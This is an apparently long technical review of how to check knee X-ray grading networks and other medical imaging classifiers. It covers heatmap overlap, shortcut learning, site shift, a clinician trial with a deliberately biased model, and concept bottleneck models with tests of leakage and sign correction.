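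Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Within a single finding, the median result was close to chance at both places (0.51 and 0.53). The labels were also made differently. Software extracted the training hospital's labels from written reports, and some of the "false" positives there were probably real findings that the labels missed. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on each label.

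When Chapagai and colleagues used local labels to recalibrate the detector at each hospital, enrichment still did not help with positive findings, but it did help find diseases the models had missed. At Stanford, detection of missed diseases improved by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. The heat was more concentrated for missed findings than for correct negatives, as one would expect if the models had come close to detecting them. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the benefit was specific to the site.

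A hospital that reviewed only half of the positive findings would have done better to choose them by confidence than by enrichment. In Hanoi, 57 per cent of the convolutional network's positive findings were false. Keeping the more confident half reduced this to 42 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50 per cent. At the training hospital, keeping the half with the highest enrichment was slightly worse than keeping all the positive findings.

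### What carries over to knees

The chest is a large target, so measuring enrichment there is like checking whether the heat is on the knee joint, not whether it is on a particular osteophyte. A measure based on OARSI sites might separate right from wrong grades better than this one did. The result probably carries over to the coarser check of the whole joint, and may be worse on a tight knee crop.

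Errors in KL grading are also harder to spot from the heatmap's location than errors in reading chest X-rays. If a network gives grade 3 to a knee that readers graded 2, it has probably overestimated an osteophyte or a slightly narrow joint space, and the heatmap will be hot on that sign. A correct grade 2 for the same knee could produce the same heatmap, because the error lies in how much weight the network gave the sign rather than in the location.

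The reversal between hospitals could easily happen with knees too, because both heat and accuracy vary by grade. In this invented example, overlap is unrelated to correctness within any grade:

| KL grade | Share of heat on the joint | Graded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 90% |

Two clinics use the same network and heatmap method and differ only in their patients. The screening clinic sees equal numbers of grades 0 and 2. On average, 38 per cent of the heat falls on the joint when the output is correct and 46 per cent when it is wrong, so more heat on the joint looks like a warning sign. The surgical clinic sees equal numbers of grades 2 and 4. Its averages are 62 per cent for correct outputs and 54 per cent for wrong ones, so more heat on the joint looks reassuring.

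Some failures at a new hospital do not change where the heatmap highlights the image. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked patients fairly well by their likelihood of fluid in the lungs (oedema), with an AUC above 0.82. But its decision threshold no longer suited the images, and the share of cases it detected fell from 42 per cent to under 1 per cent. Similarly, a KL network could grade every knee at a new clinic one step too low while its heatmaps stayed on the joint.

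Anyone with a graded test set can repeat the experiment on knees. They would record each knee's overlap and the model's probability for the predicted grade, then calculate how well each measure separates right from wrong grades, both overall and within each predicted grade. Overlap is useful as a warning signal only if it helps identify wrong grades better than the probability does alone, and if this also holds at a second hospital.

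### Clinicians and a biased model

A heatmap might still protect patients if doctors noticed when it was in the wrong place. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). The participants read real cases of acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. In six cases they also saw a model's output, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw heatmaps.

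Without any model, the clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate. The changes from that baseline, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Output only | Output and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss that the biased models caused (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result is compatible with a modest benefit, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would not have offset the whole loss.

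The clinicians had a fair chance of spotting the bias from the heatmaps. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap clearly highlighted bones, where low density is a sign of age, rather than the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

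The same shortcut would be harder to catch in a knee because osteoarthritis, unlike pneumonia, shows up in bone, at the ends of the thigh bone and shin bone. A network that estimated age from bone density and raised its KL grade for older patients could produce a heatmap with excellent overlap.

The participants were hospital generalists. Radiologists might do better, but specialists do not necessarily gain from heatmaps either. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. A model's output raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding a SmoothGrad heatmap raised it to 88.5 per cent, not a significant further gain. Developers who suspect a shortcut should therefore look for it before release instead of relying on users to recognise it in a heatmap.

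### A knee network that hardly needed the joint

Salman, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs for Five-Year Prediction*, compared where the heatmaps were hot with the effect of hiding the joint. Their patients were about to have one knee replaced, and the network predicted from an X-ray of the other knee whether surgeons would replace that one too within five years. On 734 test patients, a network that used only the front view had an AUC of 0.837.

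The joint region covered 25.0 per cent of the image and contained 37.8 per cent of the Grad-CAM heat, an enrichment of 1.5. The joint region contained 55.8 per cent of the heat from integrated gradients, which was measured on a smaller sample. A checker could reasonably report that the heat concentrated on the joint.

Yet when the researchers blacked out the joint region, the AUC only fell to 0.800, and when they blacked out everything else, it fell to 0.802. The joint and its surroundings each carried enough information to replace most of the other. The confidence interval for hiding the joint ran from a loss of 0.079 to a gain of 0.004, so the true loss could be about twice the estimate or nothing at all. When they kept only the joint and filled the rest with average grey, the AUC fell by 0.051, a clearer loss than with black.

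Someone who had seen only the heatmaps might conclude the opposite, since 62 per cent of the Grad-CAM heat was outside the joint region. They might suspect that the network was using the letters and numbers on the film. Salman and colleagues had blacked out the border of every image, but a detector still found bright, text-like spots in up to 18.5 per cent of the test images. Blanking all of these spots lowered the AUC by only 0.001. Doubling the width of the black border lowered it by 0.004 and tripling the width lowered it by 0.015, and the intervals for both changes included zero.

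Visible markings therefore explain almost none of the result. Other possible explanations include the alignment of the leg, which is medically relevant, and the amount of soft tissue, which may reflect body weight. Some of the signal may not be about disease at all. Salman and colleagues note that whether a patient has an operation also depends on the surgeon's judgement, the patient's preferences and access to care. Learning about those factors would have helped this network, but would not help one trained on KL grades. The experiment is still easy to repeat for KL grading, and it measures directly what overlap can show only indirectly.

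### The best tumour classifier had the lowest overlap

A poor match can mislead as much as a good one. In *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs*, Jones Ortega, Memon and colleagues (2026) trained three convolutional networks to recognise tumours in bone X-rays. They compared three kinds of heatmap, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, with expert outlines on 384 test images with tumours. The ranges below cover all three methods.

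| Network | Accuracy | Heat reached the tumour | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 83.3% | 78–87% | 0.091–0.095 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 83.3% | 79–81% | 0.089–0.092 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.7% | 23–24% | 0.064–0.071 |

The most accurate network had by far the worst overlap. Anyone who chose between the three by their heatmaps would have rejected it.

Part of the gap may come from the measure. Heat counted as reaching a tumour if even one pixel inside the outline was at least halfway up the scale from the heatmap's coldest point to its hottest. A heatmap with broad hot areas passes this test more easily than one with a few small peaks. For the IoU, the researchers highlighted the hottest 15 per cent of every image, so the highlighted area was the same for all three networks. The gap in IoU is much smaller.

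The IoU values are also low partly because most of the tumours were small. About two-thirds covered no more than 2.1 per cent of the X-ray. With 15 per cent of the image highlighted, the IoU for such a tumour can be at most 0.021 / 0.15 = 0.14.

The rest has three plausible explanations. ConvNeXt-Tiny may use the tumours, but these heatmap methods may show that use poorly. It may use real signs outside the outlines, such as changes in the surrounding bone. Or it may use a shortcut that happens to work on this dataset. The third can't be dismissed, because the images came from several centres and had no patient identifiers, so X-rays of one patient may have been in both the training and the test set. The only outside images were 11 X-rays, all with tumours. Covering the tumours and measuring the change in the output would help to separate these explanations, but Jones Ortega and colleagues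 make clear that they did not test faithfulness.

The team still chose EfficientNet-B3 for a later analysis that combined a classifier with a tumour-outlining program, partly because its heatmaps overlapped better with the tumours. In the versions that also used the patient's age, gender and the X-ray view, EfficientNet-B3 made 125 errors on 750 test images and missed 82 tumours, while ConvNeXt-Tiny made 91 errors and missed 65. The choice would make sense if better overlap meant that EfficientNet-B3 was more likely to work elsewhere, but nobody has shown this.

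EfficientNet-B3 wrongly detected a tumour in one X-ray, and the heatmap highlighted the far end of the foot. In another X-ray, the heatmap covered part of a real tumour, but the network classified the image as negative. The second heatmap would pass an overlap check even though the network missed the tumour.

### A network trained on pain

A reference region can also be incomplete because researchers have not identified everything in the image that matters. The best evidence is the knee-pain network whose occlusion heatmaps Teoh and colleagues describe. Its developers trained a ResNet-18 on 25,049 OAI observations to predict patients' own pain scores on a 100-point questionnaire, then tested it on 1,295 other patients.

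The network explained 16 per cent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 per cent for the KL grade. Black patients reported pain that was 10.6 points worse on average, a gap that has long been a puzzle. Adjusting for the KL grade reduced this gap by only 9 per cent, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43 per cent. The X-rays evidently show some sources of pain that the KL grade does not capture.

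A new combination of known signs did not explain the extra signal. The developers compared the predictions with 19 X-ray features that readers had scored, including the KL grade, osteophytes, narrowing and sclerosis. Together, these explained 73 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, and the link between prediction and pain was just as strong after adjusting for them. But the OAI had scored most of these features only in people who developed osteoarthritis in at least one knee. The developers set them to zero for everyone else, so some of the extra signal could be mild, familiar signs that nobody had scored.

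In the published example, the heatmap highlighted the joint space and its surroundings, as anyone would expect, but the developers acknowledged that they still could not tell which features of the knee the network was using. If it relies on a feature that the OARSI atlas omits, a check against OARSI sites could count the network's most valuable evidence as an error.

A second heatmap method showed that the patient's other knee had some influence on the prediction. Someone checking the heatmap against a reference region on one knee would count that as a mistake. But the developers had included both knees because a difference between them might help predict pain, and including both had slightly improved the predictions.

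This network had the same basic design as the ones that predicted beans and beer, and it was trained on the same cohort. All of them picked up something in knee X-rays that no radiologist reports. The pain result is more credible because the network's developers checked it without heatmaps. They retrained the network with one recruitment site left out at a time and tested it on that site. Its predictions then explained 13 per cent of the variation in pain on average, compared with 14 per cent for the original network and 10 per cent for the KL grade on the same basis. A network that depended mainly on recognising the clinic should have done much worse.

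They also adjusted for site, visit, age, sex, body mass index and other facts about the patient. The link between prediction and pain weakened by about a fifth but remained strong.

This defence is less convincing for a network trained on KL grades. The pain network could improve its predictions by using any visible cause of pain, including one that graders had always ignored. A KL network learns to reproduce the graders' decisions, so a feature they ignored can help it only if it correlates with one they used. Heat away from the known signs might therefore mark a harmless feature that accompanies the disease, such as sharpened tibial spines, or a shortcut. The pain study is a reason to investigate such heat before treating it as a fault, but not to assume that the network has discovered something. One case to investigate is the grade 2 knee that Kim and colleagues' network graded correctly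 with heat away from the joint.

### What heatmaps catch cheaply

Heatmaps are still useful for finding gross failures. If a network relies on a metal screw or a letter at the edge of the film, a reasonably faithful heatmap will show a bright patch there, and people can see that something is wrong without an OARSI grade or a radiologist. Heatmaps also require no retraining, and one person can review a hundred in well under an hour.

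The number of heatmaps determines which failures such a screen can find. If a visible fault affects a proportion p of the heatmaps, the chance of seeing it at least once among n randomly chosen ones is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Checking 60 heatmaps gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects one knee in 20, but only a 45 per cent chance of finding one that affects one in 100. Raising the chance of finding the rarer fault to 95 per cent takes about 300 heatmaps. A reader who sees only the four or five examples in a typical paper would miss the more common fault about four times in five. Including extra knees with screws, implants or large letters makes the screen more sensitive, because these are the images in which such shortcuts can appear.

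When a heatmap highlights a letter on the image, the network may be using that letter to assign the grade. Developers can check by blanking out the letters in the whole test set and measuring the change in the grades, as Salman and colleagues did for their predictions. If nothing changes, the grades did not depend on the letters. If accuracy falls, the network was using them as a shortcut, and the developer can remove them, retrain, and repeat the search in case the network has learned another shortcut.

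Heatmaps might also help monitor a network after release. In the chest study, the convolutional network's heat became less concentrated on the chest at Stanford for five of the six findings the researchers could compare. Software can detect such a change without knowing the correct diagnoses. But the direction of the change depended on the finding and the type of network, and a shift was not enough to tell whether the outputs had become less reliable. A knee clinic that saw its heatmaps change would have a reason to ask readers to grade a local sample of X-rays and compare the network's grades with theirs.

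## Having the model grade each sign separately

A red patch at the medial edge of a knee may come from an osteophyte, a narrow gap or the exposure, and the heatmap cannot show which. To avoid this ambiguity, a developer can train the software to report each finding as a grade or a measurement, such as "medial narrowing grade 2". A reader can then check the finding by grading the same site or measuring the gap with a ruler. Depending on the software's design, the KL grade may not be based on these findings, even when they are right.

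### Seven outputs from one network

The seven final layers of Tiulpin and Saarakkala's networks, one for the KL grade and six for the OARSI grades, all take the same list of averaged feature values as input. On MOST knees, kappa between the software and the readers was 0.82 for the KL grade, 0.94 for lateral narrowing and 0.90 for medial narrowing. For osteophytes, it was 0.83 at the medial edge of the thigh bone and 0.84 at the medial edge of the shin bone. At the two lateral edges, it was 0.79 and 0.84, but the abstract lists the lower figure for the thigh bone and the results section lists it for the shin bone.

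A model can have a high kappa and still assign many wrong grades. At the lateral site where kappa was 0.79, accuracy averaged over the grades was only 64 per cent.

Since all seven layers use the same feature values, it is tempting to treat the six sign grades as the reasons for the KL grade. A simplified network with three feature values shows why that can be wrong. Suppose h₁ responds to a narrow gap, h₂ to an osteophyte and h₃ to the exposure:

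KL score = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

narrowing score = h₁

osteophyte score = h₂

If a different X-ray machine raises h₃ by 1, the KL score rises by 1 and both sign scores stay the same. The signs the model reports could therefore be accurate even though the exposure raised the KL grade.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) points out that editing a sign output in such a network has no effect on the final prediction, because the network doesn't use that output to make the prediction. If the software mistakes an artefact for an osteophyte, a radiologist can correct the osteophyte grade, but the correction will not change the KL grade.

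Hsieh and colleagues' patch-based network has the same kind of parallel outputs. They report agreement only for the KL grade, so the network's sign grades remain untested.

### Measuring the gap and detecting osteophytes

Yoon, Yon and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a novel deep learning-based software developed for automatic feature extraction*, describe MediAI-OA, a program trained on OAI X-rays. It outlines the joint space, finds the narrowest gap in each compartment and divides it by the width of the shin bone's upper surface. This ratio, r, needs no pixel size and allows for large and small knees. The program then compares it with r₀, the median ratio in grade 0 knees:

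narrowing rate = 100 × (1 − r / r₀)

For example, a 2.4-millimetre gap above an 80-millimetre shin bone gives a ratio of 0.03. If the healthy median were 0.06, the narrowing rate would be 50 per cent.

Yoon and colleagues tested the program on 400 X-rays from 102 patients at their own hospital in South Korea. The mean squared error of the narrowing rate was 0.067. If the rate is expressed as a fraction, the typical error is the square root of that, or about 26 percentage points. The error in the ratio supports this reading, since it amounts to about 0.7 millimetres on an 80-millimetre shin bone. An error of this size could put a knee in the wrong grade, because Yoon and colleagues set the border between grades 2 and 3 at 50 per cent narrowing. The reference was also not fully independent, because a radiologist outlined the gap but the software calculated the width from that outline. The comparison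 therefore tests the outlining more than the measuring.

For osteophytes, the program reports only whether one is present at each of the four corners. A separate image classifier assigns the KL grade without using the width or osteophyte results. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the three results are "just visualized together" and plan a version that combines them into a grade.

### Knee-xRAI, from measurements to a grade

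Irfan and colleagues' pipeline, Knee-xRAI, goes further and calculates a KL grade from the measured signs. It summarises each knee in 50 numbers, which come from three modules:

1. The joint-space module traces the gap and supplies 22 numbers. These are the minimum width in each compartment, a profile of widths at 16 points, two narrowing rates, the ratio of the two compartments and their asymmetry.
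2. The osteophyte module crops a patch around each corner of the joint and grades it from 0 to 3. It supplies ten numbers, namely the four grades, their sum, the highest grade and four subtotals for the medial side, the lateral side, the thigh bone and the shin bone.
3. The sclerosis module examines the bone just below the shin bone's joint surface and decides whether each compartment has sclerosis. It supplies these two decisions and 16 measurements of brightness and texture.

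The asymmetry is the difference between the two minimum widths divided by their sum:

asymmetry = |medial − lateral| / (medial + lateral)

A knee with gaps of 2 and 6 pixels would have an asymmetry of 4 / 8 = 0.5.

The joint-space module is the most accurate. On 60 images, its minimum widths had an intraclass correlation of 0.87 with manual measurements. This statistic is 1 if two sets of measurements are identical, and it falls as their differences grow relative to the variation between knees. Widths vary widely in a sample that runs from healthy knees to bone-on-bone contact, so the correlation can be 0.87 even when errors are sizeable. The average error was 1.7 pixels. If the 224-pixel images spanned 140 millimetres, that would be about 1.1 millimetres, more than the 0.7-millimetre difference between the mean widths for grades 2 and 3 given earlier.

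The osteophyte module is much weaker, as the table shows. The columns use different measures and different sets of test knees, so results can be compared only within a column.

| Osteophyte site | Tiulpin and Saarakkala (kappa) | Yoon and colleagues (accuracy) | Irfan and colleagues (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medial edge of thigh bone | 0.83 | 84% | 0.58 |
| Medial edge of shin bone | 0.84 | 93% | 0.47 |
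| Lateral edge of shin bone | 0.79 or 0.84 | 90% | 0.37 |
| Lateral edge of thigh bone | 0.79 or 0.84 | 69% | 0.10 |

Both measurement systems perform worst at the lateral edge of the thigh bone. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to a groove in the bone there, whose outline changes with the beam angle and can look double. In Knee-xRAI, kappa for this site dropped from 0.67 on the validation knees to 0.10 on the 75 test knees. A kappa of 0.10 is barely better than chance, so the osteophyte grade that Knee-xRAI reports there is too unreliable to use. Tiulpin and Saarakkala had roughly 40 times as many graded knees for training, which probably explains much of the gap between the two kappa columns.

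The sclerosis module had an AUC of 0.61 on test images, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.70.

### Why narrowing counts most

Irfan and colleagues trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to calculate the KL grade from the 50 numbers. With only the joint-space numbers, its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.610. Adding the osteophyte numbers raised kappa by 0.018, and adding the sclerosis numbers raised it by 0.001. Irfan and colleagues conclude that this order mirrors the logic of the KL scale.

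A simpler explanation is that the modules often grade osteophytes wrongly, so those grades add little to the classifier, however much osteophytes matter to a radiologist. The result also fits the KL scale less well than Irfan and colleagues suggest. They say progressive loss of joint space defines grades 2 to 4, but in the original wording a definite osteophyte separates grade 2 from grade 1. A classifier that followed this wording should rely heavily on osteophytes to tell those two grades apart. Someone could test whether the ranking reflects the scale or the modules by training the same classifier on readers' OARSI grades and seeing whether osteophytes still add so little.

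### The classifier on display and the one in use

The decision-tree classifier is the part of Knee-xRAI that a user can audit, because its only input is the 50 numbers. But the grade Knee-xRAI gives the user comes from a separate network, which combines those numbers with 768 feature values taken directly from the X-ray.

| Model and input | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Audit classifier, 50 numbers | 0.629 |
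| Deployed network, X-ray and 50 numbers | 0.844 |
| Deployed network, X-ray and all 50 numbers set to their averages | 0.745 |

The deployed network agreed with the readers better than the audit classifier did, even though the network had no information about this knee's measured signs and the classifier had all of it. The X-ray therefore contains a lot of evidence that the 50 numbers do not record, and an explanation based on those numbers omits that evidence.

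The two models must also have given different grades to at least 12 per cent of the 1,656 test knees, or about 205, because the deployed network graded 66 per cent correctly and the audit classifier 54 per cent. For those knees, the audit explains the audit classifier's grade, which the user never sees.

The zeroing and shuffling experiments showed that the deployed network uses the joint-space numbers. This is stronger evidence of dependence than a heatmap provides, but it covers only one group of numbers in one network. It does not show that the deployed network reaches its grades the same way the audit classifier does.

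All these kappas may also be somewhat too high, for the same reason as Chang and Lombaert's. *KneeFS-Net* notes that the 8,260 OAI images in the same public release come from 4,130 people, and Irfan and colleagues do not mention keeping both of a person's knees in the same subset. If the split ignored the pairing, about 70 per cent of the test knees would have come from people whose other knee was in the training set.

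### Forcing the grade through the signs

A concept bottleneck model removes the direct route from the image to the grade. One part of it, g, predicts a set of named signs from the X-ray, and another part, f, predicts the KL grade from those signs alone:

KL grade = f(g(X-ray))

Koh and colleagues built such models for OAI knees, using ten signs: narrowing in both compartments, osteophytes at the four corners, and sclerosis of the thigh bone and shin bone on each side. They dropped eight rarer signs, such as cysts, because the models could not learn them from so few examples. They also merged KL grades 0 and 1, which left a scale from 0 to 3.

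The two parts can be trained in several ways. In independent training, f learns from the readers' sign grades and never sees g's predictions until testing. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both learn together, and the program minimises

error in the KL grade + λ × error in the signs

where λ sets how much the signs matter.

The bottleneck did not measurably reduce accuracy on knees. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 for joint and sequential training and 0.435 for independent training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, it did reduce accuracy: the ordinary network misclassified 17.5 per cent of the birds, the joint model 19.9 per cent and the independent model 24.0 per cent.

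The loss of accuracy depends on how completely the named signs describe the task. Espinosa Zarlenga (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026) cut the list of bird signs to 22. An independent bottleneck then identified 47.6 per cent of the birds, while a model with 500 extra unnamed numbers identified 73.3 per cent. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should accept such extra information whenever the list is incomplete, as long as the model still responds properly when someone corrects a sign.

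This argument is weaker for KL grading than for birds, because the grade is defined as a summary of a few signs. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that the readers' own ten sign grades predicted the OAI's KL grade with an error of only 0.16, so most of the bottleneck's error of about 0.42 came from misreading the signs. The 0.16 is somewhat too low, though, because the data, as in the knee-pain study, contain zeros for people whose osteophytes and sclerosis the OAI never scored, and a row of zeros partly reveals a low KL grade.

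### How extra information leaks through

A bottleneck of ten numbers can still carry information beyond the ten signs, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the model outputs a medial narrowing of 1.9 for knees with low exposure and 2.1 for knees with high exposure. A user would read both as grade 2, but f can infer the exposure from the decimals.

Margeloiu and colleagues measured it on OAI knees by training bottlenecks with only one sign at a time. Each range in the table covers the ten signs.

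| Source of the sign | Error with one sign | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' grades | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, the model's number for a single sign predicted the KL grade far better than the readers' grade of that sign did. For one sign, the error was 0.44 using the model's number and 0.80 using the readers' grade. The model's number must have contained other information about the KL grade. Independent training largely avoided this, because g was not trained to improve f's predictions.

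Rounding the signs before they reach f closes most of the gap. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes models that train the two parts separately and pass on only yes-or-no signs as free of leakage by definition. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same idea to measure leakage, as the information that unrounded signs give about the label beyond what the rounded ones give:

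leakage = I(label; unrounded signs | rounded signs)

A checker can estimate this for a knee model by training one simple classifier on the sign outputs rounded to whole OARSI grades and another on the unrounded outputs. If the second predicts the KL grade much better on new knees, the decimals carry extra information about that grade. Some of the difference may be harmless, because a narrowing score of 1.5 can reflect real uncertainty between grades 1 and 2.

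### Do the signs and the grade fit together?

To check consistency, the checker first compares the model's grade for each sign with a reader's grade, site by site, and sets aside any output as poor as Knee-xRAI's grades for lateral thigh-bone osteophytes. The checker then looks for combinations of grades that break the KL criteria. The table shows one possible translation of the criteria's original wording into OARSI grades.

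| Model's KL grade | Stated signs that conflict with it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any narrowing or osteophyte of grade 1 or higher |
| 1 | Any narrowing or osteophyte of grade 2 or higher |
| 2 | No osteophyte at any corner |
| 3 | No narrowing, or fewer than two osteophytes |
| 4 | No narrowing of grade 2 or higher, or fewer than two osteophytes |

Readers' grades will sometimes break these rules too, so the checker should also count conflicts in the readers' grades for the same knees. If the readers' grades conflict in 9 per cent of knees and the model's in 10 per cent, the model is about as consistent as the readers whose grades it was trained on. A rate of 25 per cent for the model would mean that its findings often fail to support its grade.

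A low rate of conflict does not show that the grade depends on the signs. If seven parallel outputs each closely match the readers' grades, they will be consistent with one another because the readers' grades are consistent.

### Does correcting a sign change the grade?

To test whether the model's KL grade depends on its grades for individual signs, the checker takes knees where the model and the reader grade a sign differently, replaces that one value with the reader's and runs the rest of the model again. In an invented example, a bottleneck model grades medial narrowing as 1 and outputs a KL grade of 2.1. The reader grades the narrowing as 2 and the knee as KL 3. After the narrowing value is changed to 2, the model outputs a KL grade of 2.8, which reduces the error from 0.9 to 0.2.

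Replacing the model's grade for a sign with the reader's should reduce the average error in the KL grade over many knees, and raising a narrowing grade should rarely lower the KL grade. Inserting another patient's grade for the same sign provides a control. If that improves the KL grade as much as the reader's value does, the model is not using the sign as intended.

In Koh and colleagues' knee models, correcting two signs reduced the typical error in KL grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model that gave the signs very little weight in training (λ = 0.01), replacing the predicted signs with the true ones made the predicted KL grade slightly less accurate. A bottleneck therefore doesn't guarantee that correcting the signs will make the grade more accurate.

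In Knee-xRAI, a checker who corrects a sign also has to update every number derived from it. Changing one osteophyte grade changes the sum, two of the subtotals and perhaps the maximum. If the checker edits only the grade, the network receives a summary that no real knee could produce. The deployed network also takes the X-ray as input, so whatever misled the osteophyte module can still affect the network's output directly.

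In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs to study this kind of model, which has named signs and a side path from the image. They corrected 50 signs one after another in 512 random orders. Even when they had trained the model to be accurate with every sign corrected, 91 per cent of the orders included a point where the average error was higher than with no corrections. Most of the increases were small. Adding a penalty for harmful steps during training reduced the share to 51 per cent. Someone testing a knee model should therefore correct the signs one at a time and in small groups, as a busy radiologist would, and report how often the grade becomes less accurate.

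A successful correction shows that the overall grade uses a sign's score properly, but the score may not come from the right place in the image. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that chest X-ray models trained with the same sign labels for every image in a class had nearly identical heatmaps for all the signs. A knee network could similarly base its lateral osteophyte grade on medial narrowing, because the two often occur together. Testing the network on knees with unusual combinations of signs will expose this, as will covering or editing one site in the X-ray. Removing a lateral osteophyte from the image should lower that osteophyte's grade and leave the medial narrowing grade unchanged.
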